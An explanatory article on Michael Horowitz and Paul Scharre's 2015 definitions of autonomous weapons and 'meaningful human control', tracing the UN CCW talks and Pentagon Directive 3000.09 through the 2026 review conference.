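# Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre on meaningful human control and the ethics of autonomous weapons

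## The UN debate on autonomous weapons and the authors' part in it

Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, and Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former Pentagon official, wrote two short working papers in early 2015 for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* proposes defining an autonomous weapon, roughly, as one that chooses its own targets once a person has switched it on. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* divides the campaign slogan "meaningful human control" into three components. In 2016 Horowitz published an essay in the journal *Daedalus* on the ethical case for and against such weapons.

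The papers met a practical need for clearer definitions. Diplomats in Geneva had begun discussing "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS) in May 2014 without agreeing on what counted as one. The most popular idea for dealing with them was that humans should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but there was no agreement on what that meant either. One delegate could call for a ban while thinking of humanoid robots, and another could oppose it for fear of losing the automatic guns that had protected warships from missiles since the 1980s.

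### The convention and the law of war

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with 128 states parties that restricts or bans weapons states consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. The convention contains only general provisions, and the specific rules are in five protocols on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A protocol binds only the states that consent to it, so one on autonomous weapons would not bind a country that stayed out. Campaigners often cite the 1995 laser protocol because states agreed to it before any army had put such lasers into general use.

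CCW states decide by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, as the Associated Press pointed out in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). The rule also keeps the countries that build autonomous weapons involved in the talks. Roughly every five years, the parties hold a review conference, where they can launch work on a new protocol.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already limits what soldiers may do with any weapon. A few of its rules recur throughout the debate:

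- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians.
- Proportionality: they must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions in attack: they must do what is feasible to verify a target and to spare civilians, and must call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.
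- Protection of people *hors de combat*: nobody may attack a soldier who has surrendered or whom wounds have put out of the fight.

These duties fall on people. Proportionality requires a commander to compare lives with military gain, which have no common unit, and the duty to call off an attack is hard to meet once a weapon has flown out of reach. No provision of IHL mentions autonomous weapons. Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler (2015) concluded in *CNAS Primer on LAWS for UN Delegates* that some uses of them might be illegal and others lawful. Much of the diplomacy since then has been about whether existing law is enough or states need new rules.

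### From 2012 to the first meeting in Geneva

Two documents from November 2012 set the terms of the debate. On November 19, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. On November 21, the US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", signed by Deputy Secretary Ash Carter. The directive requires the armed services to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban any weapons. It also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

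In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. The same month Article 36, a British group named after the treaty provision on legal reviews of new weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control". The phrase was useful because it let governments say what part they wanted people to keep in the use of force without first settling which machines to forbid. American officials kept using "judgment", and delegates in Geneva have disputed the choice between the two words ever since. In November 2013 the CCW states agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts, which took place in May 2014.

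### The CNAS project and its authors

CNAS set up its Ethical Autonomy project in this period, with funding from the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation. The project's stated aim was to help states, activists, academics and militaries with the legal, moral and strategic questions that greater autonomy in weapons would raise. Besides the two working papers, it produced briefings of a few pages for delegates.

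In November 2014, as states were deciding whether to continue their talks, Horowitz, Scharre and Kelley Sayler, a research associate at CNAS, published *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations*. They urged states to renew the mandate and examine the technology in more depth. They judged that LAWS "generally do not exist today", apart from simple defensive systems under human supervision, and wrote that delegates still had to work out what meaningful human control entailed. They also raised concerns about strategic stability, specifically the risk that such weapons would make a crisis between states harder to contain.

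The working papers were out by April 2015, when the second round of talks opened, and the new briefing summarised the definitions and the three components for delegates. It also put more emphasis on stability. Scharre and colleagues compared autonomous weapons with the trading software that took nearly 10% off the US stock market within a very short time on 6 May 2010, when an automated sale interacted with high-frequency trading algorithms. They said opposing weapons might interact just as unexpectedly and suggested "human circuit breakers" as a safeguard. They also acknowledged that automated air defences could steady a crisis by making an attack less tempting. They wanted a working group on stability, but most of the debate in Geneva has remained focused on humanitarian law.

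Scharre, a former Army Ranger, worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 2008 to 2013 and led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09. Horowitz spent 2013 in the Defense Department's policy office on a fellowship, and was teaching at the University of Pennsylvania when he wrote for CNAS. Their Pentagon experience shows in the papers' close attention to weapons that armies already own. It is also a reason to read the papers with some care, because the 2014 briefing defines LAWS in nearly the same words as the directive. Delegates who adopted the CNAS vocabulary were therefore adopting much of the American one. On the diplomatic question, though, Horowitz and Scharre recommended only more discussion and took no side on a treaty.

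### Directive 3000.09 since 2012

Horowitz later returned to government as the first director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office and led the revision of the directive Scharre had helped write, as Inside Defense reported at the time. The DoD's revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) took effect on 25 January 2023, replacing the 2012 text. It added a working group on autonomous weapons and kept the standard of human judgment. Horowitz told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023), and stressed that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. He later served as a deputy assistant secretary of defense.

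On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but by late September the Pentagon had not released an update, so the 2023 text was still the public statement of American policy.

It is hard to judge from the memorandum how far the revision will go. The clause on the directive refers to "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. But it also ties the update to a general policy that includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and the memorandum does not repeat the phrase about human judgment over the use of force. In a letter published by his office, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned the department against shortening tests, cutting safeguards or leaving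 commanders less room for judgment.

Horowitz was calmer in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Vinh Nguyen, a former official at the National Security Agency. He called an update sensible given the pace of the technology and found more continuity than change in the memorandum overall, but he questioned whether anyone would trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible use. Nguyen discussed the memorandum alongside the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop a contractual ban on using its model in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the model for "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

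### The Geneva talks since 2016

After informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, the CCW's 2016 review conference created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to all parties and first met in 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles from the group. According to the principles, IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. The principles are not binding and do not specify how much control a person must have.

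Under a more ambitious mandate from 2023, the group had to agree by consensus on the elements of a possible instrument, "without prejudging its nature". That condition allowed states that wanted a treaty to work on the same document as states that did not. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, put forward a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it during the talks, which took up thirty days of formal meetings over three years. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a UN General Assembly resolution of 1 December, called on the CCW states to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

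Every paragraph of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) stayed provisional to the end, under the proviso that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". This gave great power to anyone willing to reopen the text late. In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters that most countries at the meeting supported the draft, but the United States and Russia proposed changes and deletions in the last week of the mandate. A senior diplomat told her that the American position had hardened over the previous six months.

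The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying a Washington Post investigation, describes nearly 15 hours of closed-door revision on the final day. The American and Russian delegations removed a requirement that the weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, a provision on ethical considerations, and another requiring humans to review military targets identified by AI. The Post had earlier reported that American forces picked out close to 1,000 targets with the help of an Anthropic chatbot on the first day of the war with Iran. Human Rights Watch listed other deletions, including references to the weapons' design and development and to traceability, which helps investigators establish who was responsible when something goes wrong. The report still calls for human control and judgement as a condition of complying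 with the law.

Opinions of the result differed when the parties met a week later to prepare the review conference. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, in den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result". Austria's delegate said they fell well below expectations and had lost important paragraphs at the last minute, but still wanted to use them as the basis for treaty negotiations. Britain and China welcomed the report and asked for a new mandate without committing to a treaty.

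By then the main positions were clear:

- The United States prefers something closer to guidelines than to a treaty, on the ground that IHL already governs the conduct of war. Le Poidevin names Russia, India and Turkey among the states that support this view.
- Russia accepts that human control matters for compliance with IHL, but wants each state to choose its form. It sees no convincing case for new restrictions, and says that the weapons could reduce harm in war.
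- Around 100 states want legally binding rules. The campaign's own count, in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, stood at 98 midway through the November conference. If all of them are parties to the CCW, that is about three quarters of the membership.
- The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes IHL worldwide, has asked since 2021 for a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and limit the rest.
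- Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch also want a treaty, and warn that weak rules would let machines make life-and-death decisions without effective human control.

The review conference opened on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations. The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker decision, which gives experts two years to develop rules but does not settle whether they will be legally binding. According to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters account in The News International, the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and the outcome was weakened because of Russia's opposition.

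The most detailed account of the last night comes from Magnus Løvold, a partisan whose employer, Lex International, favours a treaty. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the text on the screen at about two o'clock would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both the verb and the mention of prohibitions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone. Løvold blames both powers in his headline, but the final objections he describes are Russian, which fits the news agencies' reports.

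The CCW talks will continue to require consensus for the next two years, and some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW. Governments that could not get bans through the convention have concluded them elsewhere before, on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia have joined neither treaty.

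## What makes a weapon autonomous

Scharre and Horowitz noted in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015) that people use "autonomous robot" for anything from a household vacuum cleaner to the Terminator. Engineers had drawn up scales of "levels of autonomy", but the scales rarely matched, and in 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, dropped the idea of levels. Scharre and Horowitz first defined autonomy minimally, as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. They then distinguished three things people may mean when they call one machine more autonomous than another.

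### Three dimensions of autonomy

One aspect of autonomy is the human's relationship to the machine. With a human in the loop, the machine does part of the work and then waits for a person before continuing. With a human on the loop, it runs by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. This relationship does not depend on the machine's intelligence, so even a crude machine can run unattended.

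Autonomy can also refer to the machine's complexity. Writers tend to say "automatic" for simple mechanical devices such as tripwires, "automated" for rule-based systems such as self-driving cars, and "autonomous" for machines that learn, or whose behaviour nobody can predict from reading their code. Scharre and Horowitz saw no clear boundaries between these words and expected people to keep disagreeing about which one fits a given system.

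The remaining dimension is the task the machine performs. The owner of a self-driving car still chooses the destination, so the car is autonomous in driving but not in deciding where to go. Horowitz and Scharre consider it meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task.

Horowitz and Scharre illustrate the importance of function by comparing a mine with a toaster. Once someone activates either one, the human is out of the loop, and both work by a very simple mechanical switch, so they match on human-machine relationship and on complexity. They differ only in function, which accounts for the whole difference in risk. The comparison proves only that function can matter when the other two dimensions are equal, but it does show that a rule aimed at sophisticated machines, or at unattended ones, would not pick out the dangerous ones.

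Using force also involves finding a target, tracking it, identifying it, ranking it against others, aiming, choosing when to fire, steering the weapon and detonating it. Armed forces had been automating parts of this sequence for over seventy years. In air combat beyond visual range, for example, the pilot cannot see the enemy aircraft and relies on what a computer infers from radar, along with the aircraft's altitude, speed and identification signals. The pilot may then fire a missile that nobody can recall. A person has still decided which aircraft to attack, and Scharre and Horowitz used that decision to distinguish such weapons from autonomous ones.

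### The 2015 definitions and the Pentagon's

Horowitz and Scharre kept to their 2014 view that autonomous weapons generally did not exist yet, since campaigners were worried about future weapons and called existing ones "precursors". They concluded that a definition covering "wide swathes of existing weapons" was almost certainly wrong. This rule is sensible for diplomacy because it keeps people who want a ban and people who own guided missiles talking about the same thing. It is weaker as an argument about what autonomy is, because whether a missile chooses its own target does not depend on how long armies have owned it.

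The definitions that came out of this closely resemble those in the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which the paper reprints:

| Category | Directive 3000.09 (2012) | Scharre and Horowitz |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator | Once activated, "is intended to select and engage targets" that no human has specifically decided to engage |
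| Human-supervised autonomous | An autonomous weapon whose design lets operators step in and end engagements before unacceptable damage occurs | An autonomous weapon whose operators can monitor it and halt it if necessary |
| Semi-autonomous | Intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | Automates at least one targeting function, but is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups that a human has decided on |

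Scharre and Horowitz's main addition to the directive's definition is the test of whether a human has decided to engage the specific targets. The directive relied on the word "select" and explained it in a separate entry. Scharre and Horowitz moved the explanation into the definition and used "decided" only for people, to avoid a dispute over whether machines make decisions or have free will. They also suggested that "self-targeted" and "human-targeted" might be clearer labels than "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous".

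The 2015 paper also defines both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons by what people intend them to do. The directive had used intention only for semi-autonomous weapons and defined autonomous ones by what they *can* do, so one missile could meet both descriptions. For example, a homing missile that finds its target only after launch can hit an aircraft nobody chose, although its users intend otherwise. The directive listed such missiles as semi-autonomous, provided that crews follow procedures to keep other targets out of the seeker's view. Using intention for both categories removes the overlap, but it also means that an inspector who takes the missile apart may not be able to tell which category it belongs to.

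In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) identified the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons.

### The Harpy and the HARM

In a footnote, the paper compares two weapons that destroy enemy radars. The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition. The American high-speed anti-radiation missile (HARM) is a homing missile. Scharre and Horowitz classify the Harpy as autonomous and the HARM as semi-autonomous, and the reason is mostly how long each can stay in the air:

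- The Harpy has a maximum range of 500 km and a top speed of 185 km/h. Dividing one by the other gives about 2.7 hours of flight, and more if it flies slower.
- The HARM has a maximum range of 90 km and a top speed of over 1,200 km/h, which gives about four and a half minutes.

The Harpy can therefore search for about 36 times as long. A crew can send it to an area where they only suspect there are radars and leave it to find one. A HARM fired this way would probably come down before it detected a radar, so the crew must know of a specific radar before firing. A person still chooses the HARM's target because of the missile's short flight, more than because of anything in its software. Scharre and Horowitz acknowledge that a loitering munition's sensor and algorithm may be no more sophisticated than a guided missile's.

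A HARM with the same seeker but a longer flight time could therefore count as an autonomous weapon. Horowitz and Scharre don't say how long that flight time would have to be, and they could hardly have done so, because endurance matters only for the uses it makes practical. A missile that could search for twenty minutes would be hard to classify. Under their definition, its category would depend on whether its users meant to fire it at a known radar.

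In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes how people and the Harpy divide the work of selecting a target. People have already judged that active hostile radars are lawful targets, compiled a library of their signals and set how close a match must be. The Harpy circles, picks up emissions, compares them with the library and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar stops transmitting. Sari concludes that target selection has many stages and is never left wholly to the machine. It is therefore a simplification to say that even the Harpy "selects its own targets".

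Sari nevertheless draws the line where Scharre and Horowitz did, because an attacker's legal duty to verify a target applies to the particular object. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets does not settle whether the object a sensor has detected is a launcher or, in his example, an ice-cream van. People can complete that check before launch if they chose the object beforehand, but not if the weapon is to choose it. This supports the 2015 definition better than Scharre and Horowitz's own appeal to the weapons armies already had.

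### Torpedoes, ship defences and mines

The paper treats the German Zaunkönig torpedo of the Second World War as the first guided munition. It ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones that steered it towards the noise of a ship's propeller. A submarine crew fired it only after finding a ship, because firing it into empty ocean would waste it. The torpedo is semi-autonomous by the paper's definition, even though it homed in on the ship by itself.

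The sensor-fuzed weapon is also semi-autonomous, though this is less obvious. It releases several submunitions, each with a seeker that homes in on a tank, and nobody assigns a particular tank to each one. But the weapon is in the air too briefly to search an area several kilometres across, so whoever launches it has to know where the group of vehicles is. The words "specific groups" in the definition cover weapons of this kind.

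Ship defences such as Aegis and Goalkeeper are human-supervised autonomous weapons when they operate in automatic mode. They fire at incoming missiles that meet criteria people have programmed, because an attack may leave no time for an operator to approve each shot. Operators watch and can stop the system. Horowitz and Scharre count at least 30 countries that had systems of this type in use or in development. These systems include the land-based Patriot and devices that protect armoured vehicles from rockets.

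Horowitz and Scharre say that autonomous weapons "generally" did not exist, but they make an exception for defensive systems. The exception is large, since thirty countries had such systems. They justify it on the grounds that these systems protect ships, bases and vehicles with people in or near them, fire at objects and not at people, and have operators close enough to disable them by hand. By contrast, ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot and Harpy-class munitions as evidence that the debate has wrongly treated lethal autonomy as a thing of the future.

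It is also unclear how much supervision helps at these speeds. Scharre and Horowitz concede that an operator may be unable to prevent the first wrong engagement and may only be able to stop later ones. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, went further in a 2013 report that they quote, arguing that humans are in practice out of the loop when a machine acts too fast for its supervisor.

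The encapsulated torpedo mine sits underwater until a passing ship activates it, then opens and releases a torpedo that tracks the ship. No person chose that ship as a target, and the torpedo can pursue it, so Scharre and Horowitz classify the weapon as fully autonomous. Russia and China had one such mine, the PMK-2, in service in 2015.

Horowitz and Scharre don't count ordinary mines as autonomous weapons, even though nobody chooses a mine's specific victim. They argue that mines are very simple and therefore predictable, that they stay put, and that the people who lay them know where they are, or at least know the mined area. None of these conditions appears in their definition. Simplicity belongs to the complexity dimension, which they had separated from the question of what the human and the machine each do. A known location can't be enough to exclude mines either, because in their conclusion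 they count a static weapon on a country's border as autonomous if it selects and engages targets on its own. The exclusion works only if "select" means something more than being set off by whoever comes along, and they don't explain what more it means.

Horowitz and Scharre did not intend their categories as a ranking of danger. They point out that an autonomous weapon is riskier if it moves over a wide area, targets people, or carries the firepower of a bomber rather than that of a machine gun.

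### Gubrud, Crootof and the homing missile

The sharpest disagreement over the definition concerned homing missiles. Mark Gubrud, a physicist and arms-control campaigner, published "Killer Robots and Laser-Guided Bombs" in December 2014 as a reply to Horowitz and Scharre. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, published "The Killer Robots Are Here" in the *Cardozo Law Review* in 2015. Scharre and Horowitz cite both in a footnote that answers the objection that a homing munition already selects targets on its own because it has a seeker.

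The objection has some force for missiles that lock on after launch. Such a missile is launched without data on a particular enemy plane. It flies to a point in space, turns on its seeker and looks for anything that fits its parameters. If an aircraft the pilot did not know about has strayed into view, the missile may well attack it. One could say that the missile chooses the target after the pilot chooses an area of sky.

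Horowitz and Scharre answer that if homing missiles counted, autonomous weapons would have existed for nearly three-quarters of a century, and "this entire discussion is a lot of fuss for nothing." This won't persuade anyone who accepts that autonomous weapons are that old, because a category can include both old and new weapons, and the old ones may deserve scrutiny too. They argue better when they describe how pilots use the missile. The pilot times and aims the shot so that only the intended aircraft will be in view when the seeker turns on. If the missile hits something else, it has departed from a human choice, whereas nobody chooses the particular radar that a Harpy attacks.

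This defence depends heavily on how people use the weapon. Scharre and Horowitz accept this and tell readers to study a weapon's doctrine and procedures as well as its technical specifications. A government that wants to know whether a rival's missiles are autonomous would have to trust the rival's account of its doctrine.

### The UN characterisation

The November 2024 draft from the GGE on LAWS covered systems that "identify and/or select, and engage a target" without human intervention, wording that the Congressional Research Service (2025) judged similar to the Pentagon's. The group dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December, in a text that described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components that can identify, select and engage a target. A system still meets this definition if a human operator has set the parameters of its targets.

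In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari quotes the opening of the final version, paragraph 25 of the September 2026 report. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of at least one weapon and technological components, "operating together", which can identify, select and engage a target lethally and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

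The chair, In den Bosch, explained the paragraph shortly before the report's adoption, according to an unofficial, machine-generated United Nations transcript. A "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class and the system picks the objects within it, the system is still a LAWS. This distinction separates the sensor-fuzed weapon from the Harpy, just as the 2015 definition does.

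Delegates had spent much of that week discussing what counts as a specific group of targets. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records the discussion of a draft on 1 September. Norway's delegate accepted that a convoy of enemy tanks on a given road would be a specific group, but did not think three named combatants in different parts of the battlefield would be, even though someone had picked out each of them. Scharre and Horowitz would presumably have called a weapon sent after those three semi-autonomous.

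Another proposal would have exempted a weapon only if people had determined the moment of engagement as well as the target. China objected that this would fail to exempt many non-autonomous weapons, because armies have used passively activated ones since the First World War. Israel's delegate argued that people have already made the critical judgment once they have determined the target, which is very close to the CNAS position. When In den Bosch explained the exemption in closing, he mentioned no condition about timing.

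The real break with the 2015 paper is over intention. In den Bosch said that the characterisation does not depend on the purpose for which a system was designed or on its primary function, and that the group had considered proposals in those terms and not adopted them. What matters is what the system is capable of. Several weapons could change category as a result:

- **Missiles that lock on after launch.** These are semi-autonomous in the 2015 scheme because crews intend them only for targets they have chosen. They may also be capable of striking something nobody chose, which would bring them within the opening words of paragraph 25.
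- **Guns and air defences with an automatic mode.** In 2015 sources disagreed on whether a South Korean sentry robot could fire without a person's authorisation. If it could, but its owner always required approval, the CNAS definition would make it semi-autonomous. A test of capability would count the unused mode.
- **Bombs with automatic target recognition.** Israel's SPICE-250 matches what its camera sees against target types it has learned, and its users set the policy on whether it may attack secondary targets. Under the 2015 definition that policy could decide its category. Under paragraph 25 the software might be enough.

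The exemption for chosen targets softens this. Under the draft that Singapore's delegate read out on 1 September, a system does not count as a LAWS when the people conducting the attack determine the specific target. If that test applies to each attack separately, a pilot who fires at an identified formation is not using a LAWS, and neither is a crew that sends a Harpy against one known radar. But a government reviewing a new missile before any attack has no chosen target to consider, so it would have to judge the missile by its capability. The difference between the two definitions would therefore matter most in procurement and legal review.

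The UN text refers to loss of life, which makes it narrower in this respect than the 2015 definition. Belgium's delegate worried that a similar phrase in the draft would exclude cyber weapons and less-lethal ones. The UN text probably still covers ship defences, since a system that can shoot down a missile can often shoot down a crewed aircraft. It is less certain to cover a device that only knocks rockets away from a tank.

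Paragraph 25 may count more equipment as part of the weapon than the 2015 paper did. Scharre and Horowitz included sensors, communications links and targeting processes, even on separate platforms, but only if an engagement could not occur without them. The GGE's earlier phrase, "functionally integrated", set a similar limit. In Sari's example, it excluded a weather station that sends a missile battery useful data the battery could do without. Sari doubts that the new phrase, "operating together", keeps this limit, although the chair maintained that the meaning had not changed. In a network where any of several sensors might supply the target, equipment that is not itself a weapon could become part of one.

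Decision-support software proposes targets for a person to approve. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, found that an earlier draft would not cover such software, and the final wording still requires that a system be able to act without human intervention. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the American military's definition should extend to the software that selects targets and directs force, because the lethal decision increasingly happens there. The CNAS test gives a clear answer only when the person actually decides. If an officer approves a machine's list without examining it, a human has formally decided on every target, so the weapons that strike them still count as semi-autonomous.

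## The three components of meaningful human control

The 2015 definition classifies weapons by who chooses the target, but it leaves open how large a role people should keep in using them. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) addressed that question by examining the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control". They warned that without a definition, the phrase could become "an empty platitude" that seemed to resolve the problem while everyone understood it differently.

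The law of war already covers every weapon, so they asked what a requirement of human control would add. Its supporters had raised three concerns that, in their view, existing rules do not explicitly address:

- **Accountability.** An autonomous weapon might comply with the law when it works properly, then malfunction and strike the wrong target. No human chose that target, so perhaps nobody can be held responsible.
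- **Moral responsibility.** Machines are not moral agents. Weighing expected civilian deaths against military advantage is a moral judgement as well as a legal one, and some writers think people should make it even if a machine could do so lawfully.
- **Controllability.** Armed forces generally do not want weapons they cannot control, but fear of falling behind a rival may lead them to accept more risk. A faulty autonomous weapon could also attack a large number of wrong targets.

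No single remedy would address all of these concerns. Better engineering could make a weapon controllable without making anyone accountable for its mistakes. Even a reliable weapon with an accountable commander would not satisfy someone who thinks a person must weigh each decision to kill.

### The catapult and the thrown rock

Two groups had already set out what they thought meaningful human control required. Article 36 did so when it introduced the term in 2013. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of scholars and engineers, issued stricter "minimum necessary standards" in May 2014.

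| | Article 36 | ICRAC |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Adequate information on the target area, the mission, the weapon's effects and why an object has been suggested as a target | Full awareness of the target area, and the ability to perceive and react to changes since the planning |
| Action | A positive action by a human to start the attack | Active mental participation, with enough time to deliberate on the target and the likely harm |
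| Afterwards | Accountability for those who assess the information and carry out the attack | A means of suspending or aborting the attack rapidly |

Horowitz and Scharre accepted the idea, common to both lists, that a person must act on information, and they preferred Article 36's word "adequate". They rejected requiring full awareness because people have fought without a perfect, real-time view of the target area "since at least the invention of the catapult". They rejected requiring a means of aborting an attack because nobody can call back a thrown rock or, for most of history, any other projectile. Scharre had made the point more bluntly in July 2014, writing in *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force* that ICRAC's standard, read strictly, would ban virtually every weapon since the catapult.

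The rock example supports their argument less than they wanted. A rock lands within seconds, so the thrower's information about the target has little time to go out of date. That information can go out of date when a munition searches for hours, and an abort requirement could be limited to such weapons, so that it wouldn't apply to rocks and rifles. This requirement would also be close to what armed forces were already choosing. Scharre noted in the same 2014 article that many next-generation munitions carry a communications link for retargeting in flight, and that the newest version of the Harpy keeps a person in the loop. But enemy jamming can cut such a link, so the requirement would still be a military disadvantage.

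### From existing weapons to three components

Horowitz and Scharre then surveyed how people control the weapons they already use. When a squad storms a building, a senior commander has already set the rules of engagement, a local commander has authorised the mission, and each soldier may have a fraction of a second to tell a combatant from a civilian. A pilot who bombs a fixed target may not have helped choose it, because lawyers, staff officers and commanders did that beforehand. In close air support, the main responsibility may lie with a controller on the ground. Crews at sea rely heavily on computers to find and identify ships. People divide the work differently in each case, but each person can answer for their own part.

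From these cases they drew three components of meaningful human control:

1. Human operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have the training to control it.

Horowitz and Scharre expected informed decisions and sufficient information to keep people legally accountable and morally responsible. They expected design, testing and training to keep the weapons controllable. For this, they drew on the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which lists realistic tests against adaptive adversaries, safeties in hardware and software, time limits on operation, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

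### Four cases

Having a human in the loop is not enough for meaningful human control. Horowitz and Scharre illustrate this with an example they credit to the philosopher Peter Asaro, in which a person sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. The person fires every shot but knows nothing about the target or the consequences. Both an informed decision and sufficient information are missing, and no amount of testing would supply them.

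A pilot firing beyond visual range also acts on what a machine displays, perhaps within seconds. Horowitz and Scharre hold that the pilot does have meaningful control, because he or she combines the sensor data with knowledge of the missile, the potential targets and the overall situation to judge whether to fire. This case differs in degree from the light bulb example. A pilot who saw only a symbol marked "hostile", and had no time to question it, would be close to the person in the room. Horowitz and Scharre offer no way to measure the point at which control stops being meaningful.

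When a ship's defences are in automatic mode, they fire at incoming missiles without a human deciding on each one. Horowitz and Scharre still call the control "meaningful" in "one sense or another", because people set the system's rules of engagement, decide to activate it, and monitor it so that they can turn it off. Such a system is a human-supervised autonomous weapon under their own definition, so a weapon can be autonomous and remain under meaningful human control. Many supporters of a ban had proposed requiring meaningful human control because they believed autonomous weapons were unlikely to meet that requirement.

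They did not apply the components to a loitering munition such as the Harpy, and there the result is much less clear. The crew makes a conscious decision to launch, and the weapon may be well tested. Whether the crew knows enough depends on what the decision has to cover, and the authors left that open:

- If people must control each **target**, the Harpy fails, because nobody has chosen the particular radar it will hit.
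- If they must control each **attack**, the answer depends on how much one attack can include. Sending the weapon to a small area that holds only military radars might pass, while an hours-long search of a whole region might not.
- If setting the **rules of engagement** is enough, the Harpy passes easily, provided that the rules limit it to lawful targets.

Article 36 wanted control over individual attacks, and accepted that one attack might include several target objects. Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes gave the fullest defence of this position in their 2016 briefing paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. An additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Roff and Moyes infer that a person must make a legal judgement about each attack, at the tactical level,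 and that a general's orders for a campaign cannot replace that judgement. In their view, a weapon may not move on to a new attack until a human orders it to.

Horowitz and Scharre concede that the law does not say how long a single attack may last or how far apart its targets may be. They fear that armies with wide-ranging weapons will define "attack" so broadly that a single decision covers far more than any commander can foresee. They want to require human control partly to prevent this.

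The Dutch government took the more permissive view that commanders exercise control when they plan the targeting. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), object that this leaves a weapon unrestrained after launch. A newer model of the Harpy can search for up to nine hours, and in that time the enemy may move a radar next to a school or hospital. Information that was sufficient at launch may then be wrong. ICRAC's condition about reacting to changes was meant to solve this problem.

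### A means of compliance or a new rule

Horowitz and Scharre describe two views of what meaningful human control is for. The first treats it as a principle for designing and using weapons so that people can comply with existing law. The rules are the same whether a soldier strikes a blow directly or deploys a machine that finds its own targets. The second view, which they call maximalist, treats human control as a separate requirement alongside distinction and proportionality. An autonomous weapon that could comply with all the existing rules would still be illegal if it lacked this control. Some maximalists, including Asaro, say the requirement has always been implicit in the law, and that nobody needed to state it while all force was under direct human control.

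Horowitz and Scharre did not choose between these views, but their components fit the first one better. They count information as sufficient if it lets an operator judge whether an action is lawful. A maximalist would want the operator to have enough information to make a moral decision, which may require more.

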